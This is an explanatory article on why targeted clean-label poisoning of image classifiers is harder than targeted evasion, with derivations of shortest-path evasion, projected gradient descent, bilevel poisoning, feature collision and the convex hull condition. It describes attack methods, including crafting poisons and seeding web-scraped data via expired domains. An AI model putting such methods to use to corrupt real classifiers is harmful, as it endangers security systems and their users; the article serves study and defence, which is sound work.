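# Why targeted poisoning attacks are harder than targeted evasion attacks in machine learning

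## What are targeted evasion and targeted poisoning attacks?

Targeted evasion and targeted poisoning are attacks on machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs, emails or software files into classes. In both, the attacker wants the classifier to put one chosen input, the target, into a particular wrong class. In a targeted evasion attack, the attacker edits the target after the classifier has been trained. In a targeted poisoning attack, the attacker leaves the target unchanged and edits some of the examples the classifier will learn from. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that poisoning is harder because the classifier trains on the altered data.

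Both ideas began outside deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces work on evading spam filters to 2004 and dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generates signatures for computer worms. Most work on targeted poisoning of deep neural networks dates from 2017 or later.

### Classifiers, boundaries and features

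A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. Much of the research on these attacks uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and ships (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A computer represents each image as a list of 3,072 numbers, one per pixel for each of three colours.

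The simplest classifier is linear. For each class $c$ it has a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and it gives an input $z$ the score $s_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c$. The class with the highest score becomes the prediction. Training means choosing the weights. The trainer defines a loss, a number that, in the words of the University of Washington's *Lecture 3* on the subject, "quantifies our unhappiness with the scores across the training data", and then searches for the weights that make it as small as possible:

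$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

$\theta$ is the set of all the model's weights, $f(x_i;\theta)$ is the model's output on training example $x_i$, and $y_i$ is that example's label. The usual loss $L$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For a picture of a ship, the loss is about 0.11 if the model gives "ship" a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gives "ship" 1%.

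The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one class to another. For a linear classifier the boundary between frogs and ships is flat, and consists of the points where the two scores are equal. The margin of an example is its distance from that boundary, which for a correctly classified frog is

$$\frac{s_{\text{frog}} - s_{\text{ship}}}{\lVert w_{\text{frog}} - w_{\text{ship}} \rVert}$$

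Suppose a frog scores 5 as a frog and 2 as a ship, and the difference between the two lists of weights has length 1.5. The frog then lies (5 − 2) / 1.5 = 2 units from the boundary. An attacker who wants it classified as a ship must either move the frog more than 2 units towards the ships or move the boundary past the frog.

A flat boundary separates raw pixels poorly, so a deep neural network transforms the image first. Its feature extractor, usually written $\phi$, turns the image into a vector of numbers that reflects what the image shows, and a final linear layer classifies that vector. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) attacked InceptionV3, an image network whose feature vector has 2,048 entries, in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Two images that look quite different to a person can be close together in feature space, which attackers exploit.

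Victims train such networks in two ways. In transfer learning, as Zhu et al. and Shafahi et al. use the term, the victim freezes an existing feature extractor and trains only a new linear layer on its own data. This is common in industry, where labelled data are often scarce. In end-to-end training, the victim trains the extractor and the linear layer together, starting from random or pretrained weights.

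A model generalises if it does well on inputs that it did not see in training. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* describes overfitting as fitting "closer to our training data than to the underlying distribution". Both matter to a poisoner because the target is not in the training set, so altered examples can affect the model's prediction for the target only if what the model learns from them extends to that unseen input.

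### One frog photograph, two attacks

In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, an attacker wants a model to classify a particular photograph of a frog as a ship. The same goal could motivate either kind of attack. The photograph is the target, and "ship" is the poison class, the wrong class the attacker wants the model to assign to it.

An evader edits the photograph of the frog, usually by adding a perturbation, a change to the pixel values so small that a person still sees a frog. A common rule limits how much each pixel may change. Within that limit, the evader looks for the perturbation that makes the trained model most confident in the label "ship". The attack leaves the model's weights unchanged.

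In the poisoning attack of Zhu and colleagues, the victim starts with a network pretrained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and trains it further on 500 others, 50 from each class. The attacker perturbs five of the 50 ship images, called poisons, again under a cap, so that they still look like ships and keep their label. After training on all 500 images, the victim uses the model to classify the frog image, which is unmodified and was in neither training set. The attack succeeds if the model classifies the frog as a ship. Zhu and colleagues repeated the trial with 50 different frogs as the target. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model assigns the target to the poison class.

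Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe the difference geometrically. Evasion moves the target across a fixed decision boundary, while poisoning moves the boundary towards the target. If the boundary moves too far, the model will also misclassify other inputs, and the victim may notice. Suciu and colleagues therefore also measure a poisoning attack's collateral damage, by dividing the poisoned classifier's performance by that of a clean one. An evasion attacker has no such side effect to control, because the model treats every other input as before.

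Attackers often choose poisoning over evasion because they cannot alter the input they want misclassified. Shafahi and colleagues imagine a retailer who wants a spam filter to catch a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot rewrite those emails, but can send its own messages to people inside the organisation that uses the filter and wait for those messages to enter the training data. Similarly, an attacker trying to fool face recognition at a staffed security desk cannot easily tamper with what the camera sees, because a guard would notice.

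### What the attacker can change, know and check

NIST sorts attackers by their capabilities. Evasion requires control of test data, here the frog photograph, while poisoning requires control of some training data. Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, including its training data and architecture (the layout of the network). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside, though some can send it inputs and read the answers. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls in between.

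These labels mean somewhat different things for evasion and poisoning. A white-box evasion attacker has the weights of the model that will classify the edited photograph. The white-box poisoner in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) knows the clean training data, the architecture and the training scheme, but not the poisoned model's weights, which do not exist until the victim has trained it. The grey-box poisoner in *Witches' Brew* (2020) knows the architecture but not the random starting weights, the grouping of examples into batches, or the random crops or flips applied to images during training. Zhu and colleagues give their attacker no access to the victim, so the attacker collects similar data and trains substitute models. They call a trial grey-box if the victim's architecture is among the substitutes and black-box if it is not. An attack's transferability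 is how well it works on the real victim after being built on substitutes.

Suciu and colleagues found the three-way division too coarse. They instead describe attackers by which input features they know, what they know about the learning algorithm, which training examples they hold, and which features they can modify. Their example is a commercial malware detector with a publicly known architecture, private training data, and some disclosed and some secret features, which makes it neither a white box nor a black box.

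A black-box evader with query access can submit an edited frog image to the victim model, see how it is classified and adjust it. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The poisoner in Zhu and colleagues' attack gets no such feedback. They can test the poisons on their own substitute models, but must release them before the victim model has finished training.

Targeted poisoning is almost trivial if the attacker assigns the labels, because the attacker can add a copy of the frog photograph to the training set, label it "ship", and let the model memorise it. For that reason, NIST notes, researchers mostly study targeted poisoning in the clean-label setting, where the attacker has no control over labels. A clean-label poison is one whose label a human checker would accept as correct. This restriction is realistic because an attacker can leave doctored images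 of ships on the web for a scraper to collect, and the victim's own staff will then correctly label them as ships.

The last limit is the poison budget, the share of the training set that the attacker may alter. Zhu and colleagues report a budget of 1%, which is five ship images out of 500. If the 48,000 pretraining images are also counted, the share falls to about 0.01%, so a budget is hard to interpret without knowing which training set it refers to. Attackers can sometimes control a small share of a very large collection. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites earlier work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection such as LAION-400M (40,000 of 400 million images) by buying expired domains that the collection still pointed to.

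### Indiscriminate poisoning and backdoors

"Poisoning" also covers indiscriminate, or availability, attacks, which aim to lower a model's overall accuracy until it is useless. Shafahi and colleagues cite a result in which altering 3% of the training set cut test accuracy by 11%, even against strong defences. Routine accuracy checks reveal this kind of damage but miss targeted attacks, which leave overall accuracy nearly intact.

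Targeted poisoning is easier than indiscriminate poisoning. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) explains that an indiscriminate attack has to change the model substantially, while a targeted one needs less control over the training set. This is consistent with the claim of Zhu and colleagues, who compare targeted poisoning with evasion. Some authors use "targeted" more broadly, to cover whole groups of inputs. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes attacks on a chosen subpopulation, although targeting a single frog is a rather different problem from targeting all frogs of a certain kind.

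Backdoor attacks combine elements of poisoning and evasion. The attacker plants a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, in some training images, and the model learns to associate the patch with "ship". Later the attacker adds the patch to the frog photograph. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a backdoor, like evasion, doesn't work if the attacker cannot modify the target image. Because the model has a simple cue to learn and the attacker supplies it again at test time, high success rates for backdoors don't show much about how hard it is to poison a model so that it misclassifies an unmodified frog photograph.

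### The 2019 claim and the meanings of "harder"

Section 3.1 of the paper by Zhu and colleagues begins, "Targeted poisoning attacks are more difficult to pull off than targeted evasion attacks." They reason that an evader faces a model that stays the same whatever the edit, and can simply look for the shortest path to the decision boundary. A poisoner has to get the wrong answer from a model that has since trained on the altered data. In the introduction, they add that the decision boundary is less predictable after poisoned training than in an evasion attack, where it may be unknown but is fixed, and that the poisoner cannot count on being able to query the victim model. They support the comparison only with argument, as the paper's experiments compare two poisoning methods and include no evasion attack.

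"Harder" can mean at least three things. It can mean computationally harder, so that finding a good attack takes more calculation or poses a problem that known methods solve less reliably. An evader optimises against fixed weights, whereas a poisoner's optimisation has the victim's training nested inside it, which makes it a bilevel problem. "Harder" can also mean less likely to succeed, where success is getting the model to classify the frog as a ship. Comparing the two attacks' chances of success requires giving both attackers similar knowledge and similar limits on what they may change. Finally, it can mean that the attack needs more access to the system or more altered data.

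An attack can be easy in one of these senses and hard in another. The mislabelled copy of the frog takes no computation and will very likely work, but it requires power over labels that few attackers have. Evading a spam filter may take little computation, but the retailer can't do it because it cannot edit the competitor's email. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a frozen feature extractor with a single clean-label poison among 1,801 training images and succeeded in all 1,099 trials. Their attack was demanding only in that it assumed complete knowledge of the extractor. The reasons that Zhu and colleagues give also involve different senses of difficulty. The shortest-path argument is mainly about computation, the unpredictable boundary affects the chance of success, and the missing queries are a matter of access.

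## Why can an evader seek the shortest path to the boundary when a poisoner cannot?

The shortest-path argument of Zhu and colleagues depends on the evader having a finished model to attack. If the model is linear, the evader can calculate the shortest path with simple algebra. If it is a deep network, the evader has to search for the path, but can do so using the same weights that will later classify the edited photograph. A poisoner cannot search this way because the victim has not yet trained the final model.

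### The shortest path across a flat boundary

Take a linear classifier with two classes and a single score, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. For frogs and ships, $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weights, and $f(x)$ is the number of points by which "frog" leads "ship". If the evader adds a perturbation $r$ to the input, the score becomes

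$$f(x + r) = f(x) + w \cdot r$$

To reach the boundary, where the score is zero, the evader needs $w \cdot r = -f(x)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits what a perturbation of a given length can achieve, since $|w \cdot r| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert$, with equality only if $r$ points along $w$ or directly against it. No perturbation shorter than $|f(x)| / \lVert w \rVert$ can therefore reach the boundary, and exactly one of that length does:

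$$r^* = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bases an attack on this formula. The evader moves the input along the perpendicular to the boundary and slightly past it. The frog in the previous section had a lead of 3 and a weight difference of length 1.5, so its shortest path to the boundary has length 3/1.5 = 2.

Attacks on images usually cap the change to each pixel instead of the total length. If no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the attacker does best by moving every value by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This changes the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which mathematicians write $\lVert w \rVert_1$. The smallest cap under which the evader can reach the boundary is then

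$$\epsilon^* = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert_1}$$

Suppose that the frog photograph's 3,072 pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that all 3,072 weights in $w$ have the same size. If $w$ has length 1.5, each weight has a size of about 0.027, and these sizes add up to about 83. To change the score by 3, the evader needs a cap of 3 / 83, or about 0.036, on the change to each value. That is about nine of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Changing one pixel value by its whole range would change the score by only 0.027. If the evader moved every value by 0.036 in a random direction, the effects on the score would mostly cancel, and it would typically change by only about 0.05.

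Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) put this in general terms in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, an attacker who can change each input by up to $\epsilon$ can change the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even if $\epsilon$ stays fixed. They tested this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% on images altered by up to a quarter of the brightness range per pixel.

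Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the original score also tends to grow with the number of inputs, so the ratio of the change in score to the original score stays the same. They enlarged the digit images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and retrained the classifier. The length of the perturbation that made it mislabel 99% of the test digits grew from 4.6 to 31, but the change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases. When an image has many pixels, an evader can change the score a lot by changing each pixel a little. Whether those changes are small enough to escape notice also depends on the size of the lead relative to the weights, and the frog calculation assumed a lead of 3.

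For deep networks, the required changes are often tiny. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured perturbations averaging 2.3% and 3.0% of the length of the image vector for two CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.19% for GoogLeNet, a larger network trained on photographs. Finding each perturbation took about a second or less. These perturbations moved images into whichever wrong class was closest. A targeted evader may need a larger change, since "ship" must outscore "frog" and every other class.

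### Searching a deep network

The boundary of a deep network is curved, so no formula gives the shortest path. The DeepFool attack approximates it by treating the network as linear around the current image, moving to the boundary of that approximation, and repeating from the new point until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that this may not find the shortest perturbation. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) describes two ways to check. A minimal perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, and shrinking it even slightly returns the image to its original class.

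Zhu and colleagues illustrate evasion with another method, projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a network's robustness. They used it to raise the loss on the correct label. The targeted version lowers the loss on the class the attacker wants, by repeating the update

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta - \alpha \,\text{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\, L\big(f(x_t + \delta;\theta),\, y_p\big)\Big)$$

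Here $x_t$ is the frog photograph, $\delta$ the perturbation, $y_p$ the label "ship" and $\alpha$ a small step size. The attacker starts from a random perturbation within the cap $\epsilon$ and runs the edited photograph through the network to get the loss for "ship". Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease that loss. Training uses these gradients to change the weights $\theta$, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead. The attacker moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, trims any change that exceeds $\epsilon$ (the "projection") and repeats the process.

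Strictly speaking, this is a search for the most confident wrong answer within a fixed distance, not for the shortest path to the boundary. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) distinguish the two aims in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and prefer the confident wrong answer for black-box attacks, because an image well past a substitute model's boundary is more likely to be past the victim's boundary too. The argument of Zhu and colleagues still holds, since both searches need a boundary that doesn't move.

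The evader's search gives consistent results even though the loss of a deep network is a very uneven function of the pixels, with many separate peaks and valleys where a search could get stuck. Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart, but the final losses were all similar, with no extreme outliers. A better perturbation might exist, but an evader who runs the search a few times can expect to do about as well as gradients allow. The same pattern appeared in networks trained to withstand such attacks, though the attacks were much less effective against them.

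### An unknown boundary that stays put

A black-box evader cannot compute these gradients on the victim. But because the boundary is fixed, everything the attacker learns about it remains true.

An evader with query access could submit an equal blend of the frog photograph and a photograph of a ship. If the model labels it "ship", the evader next tries a blend with more frog, and otherwise one with more ship. Each answer halves the interval known to contain a label change, so ten queries locate a crossing to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two photographs. The blend at that point may look odd, but the evader can work back from it towards the original frog. Each answer is useful only in combination with the earlier ones, which could be out of date if the victim retrained after every query.

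The evader can also use the answers to train a substitute model that imitates the victim, and run projected gradient descent on the substitute. An imperfect substitute will point in a somewhat wrong direction. Demontis and colleagues show that, when the loss is roughly linear, the perturbation's effect is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the substitute's gradient and the victim's. If the boundary is flat and 2 units away, an evader whose direction is off by 60 degrees has to travel 4 units. In their experiments on handwritten 8s and 9s, this cosine had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratio of the black-box attack's effect to the white-box attack's effect.

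An evader can check whether the edited photograph works with a final query, because the model it queries is the one under attack. An evader without query access cannot test the edit before the real attempt, but the edit still does not move the victim model's boundary.

### Poisoning as a bilevel problem

In evasion, the attacker minimises $L(f(x_t + \delta;\theta), y_p)$ over $\delta$, with $\theta$ constant. The poisoner wants the same low loss for the label "ship" but may not touch $x_t$. In the notation used here, the bilevel problem in *Witches' Brew* is, for one target,

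$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x_t;\theta^*(\delta)),\, y_p\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i + \delta_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

Now $\delta$ is a collection of changes to training images. Each change $\delta_i$ is zero for images the attacker does not control and stays under the cap $\epsilon$ for the poisons.

The expression on the right, the inner problem, is ordinary training. The victim looks for weights that fit all $n$ examples, including the poisons, without considering how those weights classify the frog photograph. The expression on the left, the outer problem, is the attacker's search for poisons that will make the victim's trained model classify the frog as a ship. The attacker would have to train a model from start to finish to evaluate a single set of poisons exactly, whereas an evader can evaluate a perturbation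 by running one image through the network.

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, extended this kind of formulation to attackers who want a particular wrong class. They note that the attacker's objective depends on the poisons only indirectly, through the trained weights. The formula above shows this too, since $x_t$ has no $\delta$ attached to it. By the chain rule, the gradient that the poisoner needs is

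$$\frac{dL}{d\delta} = \left(\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta} L\big(f(x_t;\theta^*),\, y_p\big)$$

The last factor is how the frog's loss would change if the weights changed, and backpropagation computes it with little computing time. The factor in brackets is how the trained weights would change if the attacker altered a pixel of a poison and the victim repeated the training.

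If the poisoner held the weights fixed, as the evader does, the factor in brackets would be zero, and so would the whole gradient. Editing a photograph of a ship doesn't change how an already trained model classifies a photograph of a frog, so projected gradient descent would have no direction in which to move. The poisoner therefore has to predict the effect of retraining before taking the first step. Demontis and colleagues, who treat both attacks within one mathematical framework, call poisoning attacks "more difficult to derive than evasion ones" for this reason. Attackers can approximate the missing factor, though some methods take more computation than others.

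Zhao and colleagues describe targeted poisoning as a min-min problem, because the attacker and the victim are both minimising a loss. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker tries to maximise the error that the victim is trying to minimise. A targeted poisoner faces less direct opposition, since the frog photograph is not in the training set and the victim's loss has no term for classifying it correctly. The poisoner must still overcome the influence of the clean examples, which contributed 495 terms to the fine-tuning loss in the trial by Zhu and colleagues, including 50 from correctly labelled frogs.

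A further difficulty is that training may have more than one solution, which is why the inner problem uses $\in$. In a deep network, many different settings of the weights fit the data about equally well. The victim's random starting weights influence which one training reaches, so the same poisons can produce different boundaries on different runs.

*Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) also cites a proof that bilevel problems are NP-hard even if the outer objective is linear and the inner one quadratic, which means that no known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time. The proof concerns the worst cases, which a typical poisoning attack may not resemble. Evading a deep network also looked intractable in theory until Mądry and colleagues found that simple gradient steps usually work. The vanishing gradient is a better reason to think that poisoning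 takes more computation, because it affects every attempt.

A poisoner can define a kind of shortest path through the space of possible weights. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* measures a "poisoning distance" by starting from the weights of a clean model and finding the smallest single gradient step that would make the model assign the target to the poison class. An attacker who could edit the weights would take that step. A poisoner has to find training data from which the victim would learn such weights, and there may be none within the budget. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) derives a minimum share of poisoned data that an attacker needs before training can settle on a given set of weights.

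The poisoning distance, which is the length of the path through weight space, is only part of what makes a target hard to poison. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* compares the poison class that attacks reached most often with the one they reached least often. The easier poison class was closer on average for eight of the ten. For cats the distances were nearly equal, and for horses the easier class was clearly further away, at 0.137 against 0.106.

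### A worked example with class means

The inner problem can be solved exactly for a very simple learner. Suppose a victim has 200 training points on a line, 100 from each of two classes. The first class has its mean at 0 and the second at 10. The victim assigns any new point to the class with the nearer mean, so the decision boundary is at 5. The target belongs to the first class and lies at 3.

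The evader only needs to move the target by just over 2 to cross the boundary, regardless of the number of training points.

The poisoner leaves the target at 3 and adds points labelled as the second class to move that class's mean, and therefore the boundary, to the left. We assume for now that the attacker can choose the labels. An obvious first attempt is to add one point at 3, a mislabelled copy of the target. The second class then has 101 points, its mean falls from 10 to 1,003 / 101, or about 9.93, and the boundary moves from 5 to about 4.97. The target is still well inside the first class.

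To flip the target, the attacker has to bring the boundary below 3, which means bringing the second class's mean below 6. With $k$ poisons at position $p$, the condition is

$$\frac{1000 + kp}{100 + k} < 6, \quad \text{or} \quad k > \frac{400}{6 - p} \quad \text{for } p < 6$$

| Position of the poisons | Poisons needed | Share of the final training set |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 4 | 2% |
| −10 | 26 | 12% |
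| 0 | 67 | 25% |
| 3 (on the target) | 134 | 40% |
| 5 (on the clean boundary) | 401 | 67% |
| 6 or higher | impossible | – |

The attack takes 134 poisons at the target's own position but only 67 at 0, in the middle of the first class, so the poisons closest to the target are not the most efficient. This learner averages its data, so poisons farther from the second class's mean shift it more, and a poison at 0 is farther away than one at 3. The attack works even though the victim would still classify the 67 poisons at 0 as members of the first class, against their labels.

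A clean-label attacker is much worse off, because points that could pass as genuine members of the second class lie mostly above 5, where poisons are weakest or cannot work. An attacker would need only four poisons at −100, but anyone who looked at the data would notice them. Any successful attack on this learner also makes it misclassify every point of the first class between 3 and 5, because the attacker has only one boundary to move.

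To compare the two attackers under equal limits, suppose the poisoner cannot add points but may shift existing ones by 2.01, the distance the evader shifts the target. Shifting 1% of the training points, or two points of the second class, moves the boundary by 0.02. To push the boundary past 3, the poisoner would have to shift all 200 training points by the full 2.01.

### Clean data and the learning rule

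In this example, the clean data weaken each poison's effect because the poisons are averaged with 100 clean points. With 1,000 clean points in each class, the attacker would need 1,334 poisons placed at 3 or 667 placed at 0, while the evader's distance would still be just over 2.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proves a stronger version of this result for a detector used in computer security. The detector flags any input that is further than a set radius from the mean of its training data. A poisoner wants it to accept one particular malicious input, so they send it points that it accepts as normal. These points become training data and gradually move the mean towards the malicious input. Kloft and Laskov showed that the best place for each poison point is on the line from the current mean to the malicious input, at the edge of the accepted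 region, so the poisoner gains most by moving the mean as far as the rules allow, as in the class-mean example.

If the detector keeps all its data, shifting the mean by $D$ radii takes at least $n(e^D - 1)$ poisons, where $n$ is the initial number of training points. With 100 initial points, that is at least 172 poisons for a shift of one radius and 1,909 for three. The number grows exponentially with distance because each poison enlarges the data set, so the next one moves the mean less. Many detectors, however, discard old data to keep up with changing traffic. If the detector removes an average or randomly chosen point for each new one, a shift of three radii takes only about 300 poisons, since the attack gradually replaces the clean data. These figures assume the attacker controls all incoming data.

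A different learning rule can remove the resistance. Suppose the victim in the worked example uses the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point. One poison labelled as the second class now flips the target at 3, whether the victim has 200 clean points or two million, as long as the poison is closer to the target than any clean first-class point. The 67 poisons at 0 would achieve nothing if some clean first-class point was closer to 3 than they were. An attacker who prepared for the wrong rule would either use far more poisons than needed or put them where they have no effect. An evader doesn't have this problem, because the learning rule affects evasion only through the boundary it has already produced.

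Support vector machines fall between these extremes. They draw the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes, and its position depends only on the training points closest to it or on the wrong side. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) searched by computer for the most damaging position for a single mislabelled point among 50 clean ones in a plane. When the machine drew a straight boundary, the poison moved outwards until it hit a corner of the permitted area, much like the distant poisons in the table. The poison settled inside the area when the paper used a version that can draw curved boundaries, in which each training point mainly influences its own surroundings.

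They also attacked straight-boundary machines that told pairs of handwritten digits apart, each trained on 100 images. In their example runs, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, so a hundred clean examples offer much less protection under this rule than when the victim takes averages. The attack was indiscriminate and used a false label, so it does not show how easily a clean-label poisoner could flip a chosen target.

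Deep networks can memorise individual examples, and in this respect they resemble the nearest-neighbour rule more than the class-mean rule. But clean-label poisons must still look like ships, so their effect on the frog's classification depends on where the network's feature extractor places them.

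## Why can poisons close to the target fail while distant ones succeed?

If the victim freezes the feature extractor $\phi$ and trains only a new linear layer, training cannot change where an image lies in feature space. An attacker who knows $\phi$ can compute the position of every poison in advance and is uncertain only about where the victim's linear decision boundary will lie. Placing the poisons as close to the target as possible often works, but closeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for the attack to succeed.

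### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues call their version of this plan feature collision. The attacker starts from a base image $x_b$ of the poison class, here an ordinary photograph of a ship, and solves

$$x_p = \arg\min_{x}\; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_t) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - x_b \rVert^2$$

The left-hand term is the squared distance in feature space between the poison and the frog photograph $x_t$. Lowering it moves the poison's features closer to the frog's. The right-hand term is the squared distance in pixels between the poison and the original ship photograph. Keeping it low ensures that a person still sees a ship and labels the image as one. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker alternates between a gradient step that reduces the feature distance and a step that pulls the pixels back towards the ship photograph. Both steps use only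 the fixed function $\phi$, so the attacker avoids the bilevel problem.

A clean model would classify the finished poison as a frog. But the poison is labeled "ship", so the victim's training tends to move the decision boundary until the poison lies on the ship side. The target is right beside the poison, and nothing in the victim's loss keeps the target on the frog side. According to Zhu and colleagues, the target must also end up on the ship side if the poison is closer to the target than to the new boundary. For example, if the boundary is 2 units from the poison, it cannot pass between the poison and a target 1 unit away.

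Shafahi and colleagues succeeded with this attack in all 1,099 trials, using one poison each time. The victim was an InceptionV3 network with a new linear layer that told dogs from fish, trained on 900 images of each. An earlier method, which estimated how each training example influences a prediction, had succeeded in 57% of trials on the same task. The poisoned models gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%, while their accuracy on the test set fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The poison rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees. In their supplement, Shafahi and colleagues report the same success rate when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 2 steps out of 255, and when cats were a third class.

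They did not expect such results in general. The linear layer had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so the victim could fit every example, including one labeled "dog" whose features lay among those of the fish. (Strictly, this requires linearly independent feature vectors, a stronger condition than the absence of duplicate images that they mention.) The poisons were also very close to their targets. The attacker stopped adjusting a poison after 1,000 steps or once it was within 3 units of the target, a threshold based on the smallest distance between any two training images.

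### A counterexample in two dimensions

Zhu and colleagues drew a two-feature example in which poisons close to the target fail. We can check this with numbers by placing the target, a frog, at (0, 0), with the clean frogs to its left and the clean ships to its right. Two poisons labelled "ship" are at (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.5). Each is about 0.51 from the target, and they may well be the closest training points to it. But a victim whose decision boundary is a vertical line through (0.05, 0) classifies both poisons as ships and still classifies the target as a frog. The poisons are only 0.05 from this boundary, about a tenth of their distance from the target, so they don't meet the condition for a successful collision.

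Now put the poisons at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), about four times as far away. A linear rule gives a point $(a, b)$ the score $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$, and a positive score means "ship". If the rule classifies both poisons as ships, then

$$-2w_1 + c > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad 2w_1 + c > 0$$

Adding these gives $2c > 0$, and $c$ is the score of the target, which is at (0, 0). So any linear rule that puts both poisons in the ship class also puts the target there, no matter how the victim found that rule.

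### The convex hull condition

The distant poisons work because the target lies between them. Proposition 1 of Zhu and colleagues extends this to any number of poisons and dimensions. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. The hull of two points is the segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a triangle. According to the proposition, these two statements are equivalent:

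- Every linear classifier that assigns all the poisons to the poison class also assigns the target to it.
- The target's features lie in the convex hull of the poisons' features, so that $\phi(x_t) = \sum_j c_j\, \phi(x_p^{(j)})$ with $c_j \ge 0$ and $\sum_j c_j = 1$.

To prove that the hull condition is enough, take any linear classifier that labels every poison "ship". Let $h(x)$ be the lead of "ship" over "frog" for an image $x$. This lead is a linear function of the features plus a constant. Because the weights add up to one, the target's lead is the weighted average of the poisons' leads:

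$$h(x_t) = \sum_j c_j\, h(x_p^{(j)})$$

Every poison has a positive lead, so the average is positive too. The same is true of the lead over every other class, so the classifier must label the target "ship".

To prove the converse, suppose that the target's features $t$ lie outside the hull. The task is to find a linear classifier that labels all the poisons "ship" but not the target. Let $u$ be the point of the hull closest to $t$, and give each point $z$ the score

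$$s(z) = (u - t) \cdot (z - u) + \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert u - t \rVert^2$$

The boundary of this classifier perpendicularly bisects the segment from $t$ to $u$. The target's score is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - t \rVert^2$, which is negative. Let $p$ be the features of any poison. If $(u - t) \cdot (p - u)$ were negative, a small step from $u$ towards $p$ would reduce the distance to $t$ while staying inside the hull, which contains the whole segment from $u$ to $p$. That contradicts the choice of $u$ as the closest point, so the product is zero or more, and the poison's score is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - t \rVert^2$. The classifier therefore labels every poison "ship" but not the target.

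For the two close poisons, $u$ is (0.1, 0), and this construction gives exactly the vertical line through (0.05, 0).

### How far the poisons have to move

The proposition allows individual poisons to be far from the target, but they cannot all lie among the ships in feature space. The averaging formula holds for every linear classifier on these features, including one trained on clean data. Suppose the clean model scores the target 3 points higher as a frog than as a ship. If the target lies in the poisons' convex hull, the weighted average of this lead across the poisons must also be 3. At least one poison labeled "ship" must therefore have a lead at least as large as the target's.

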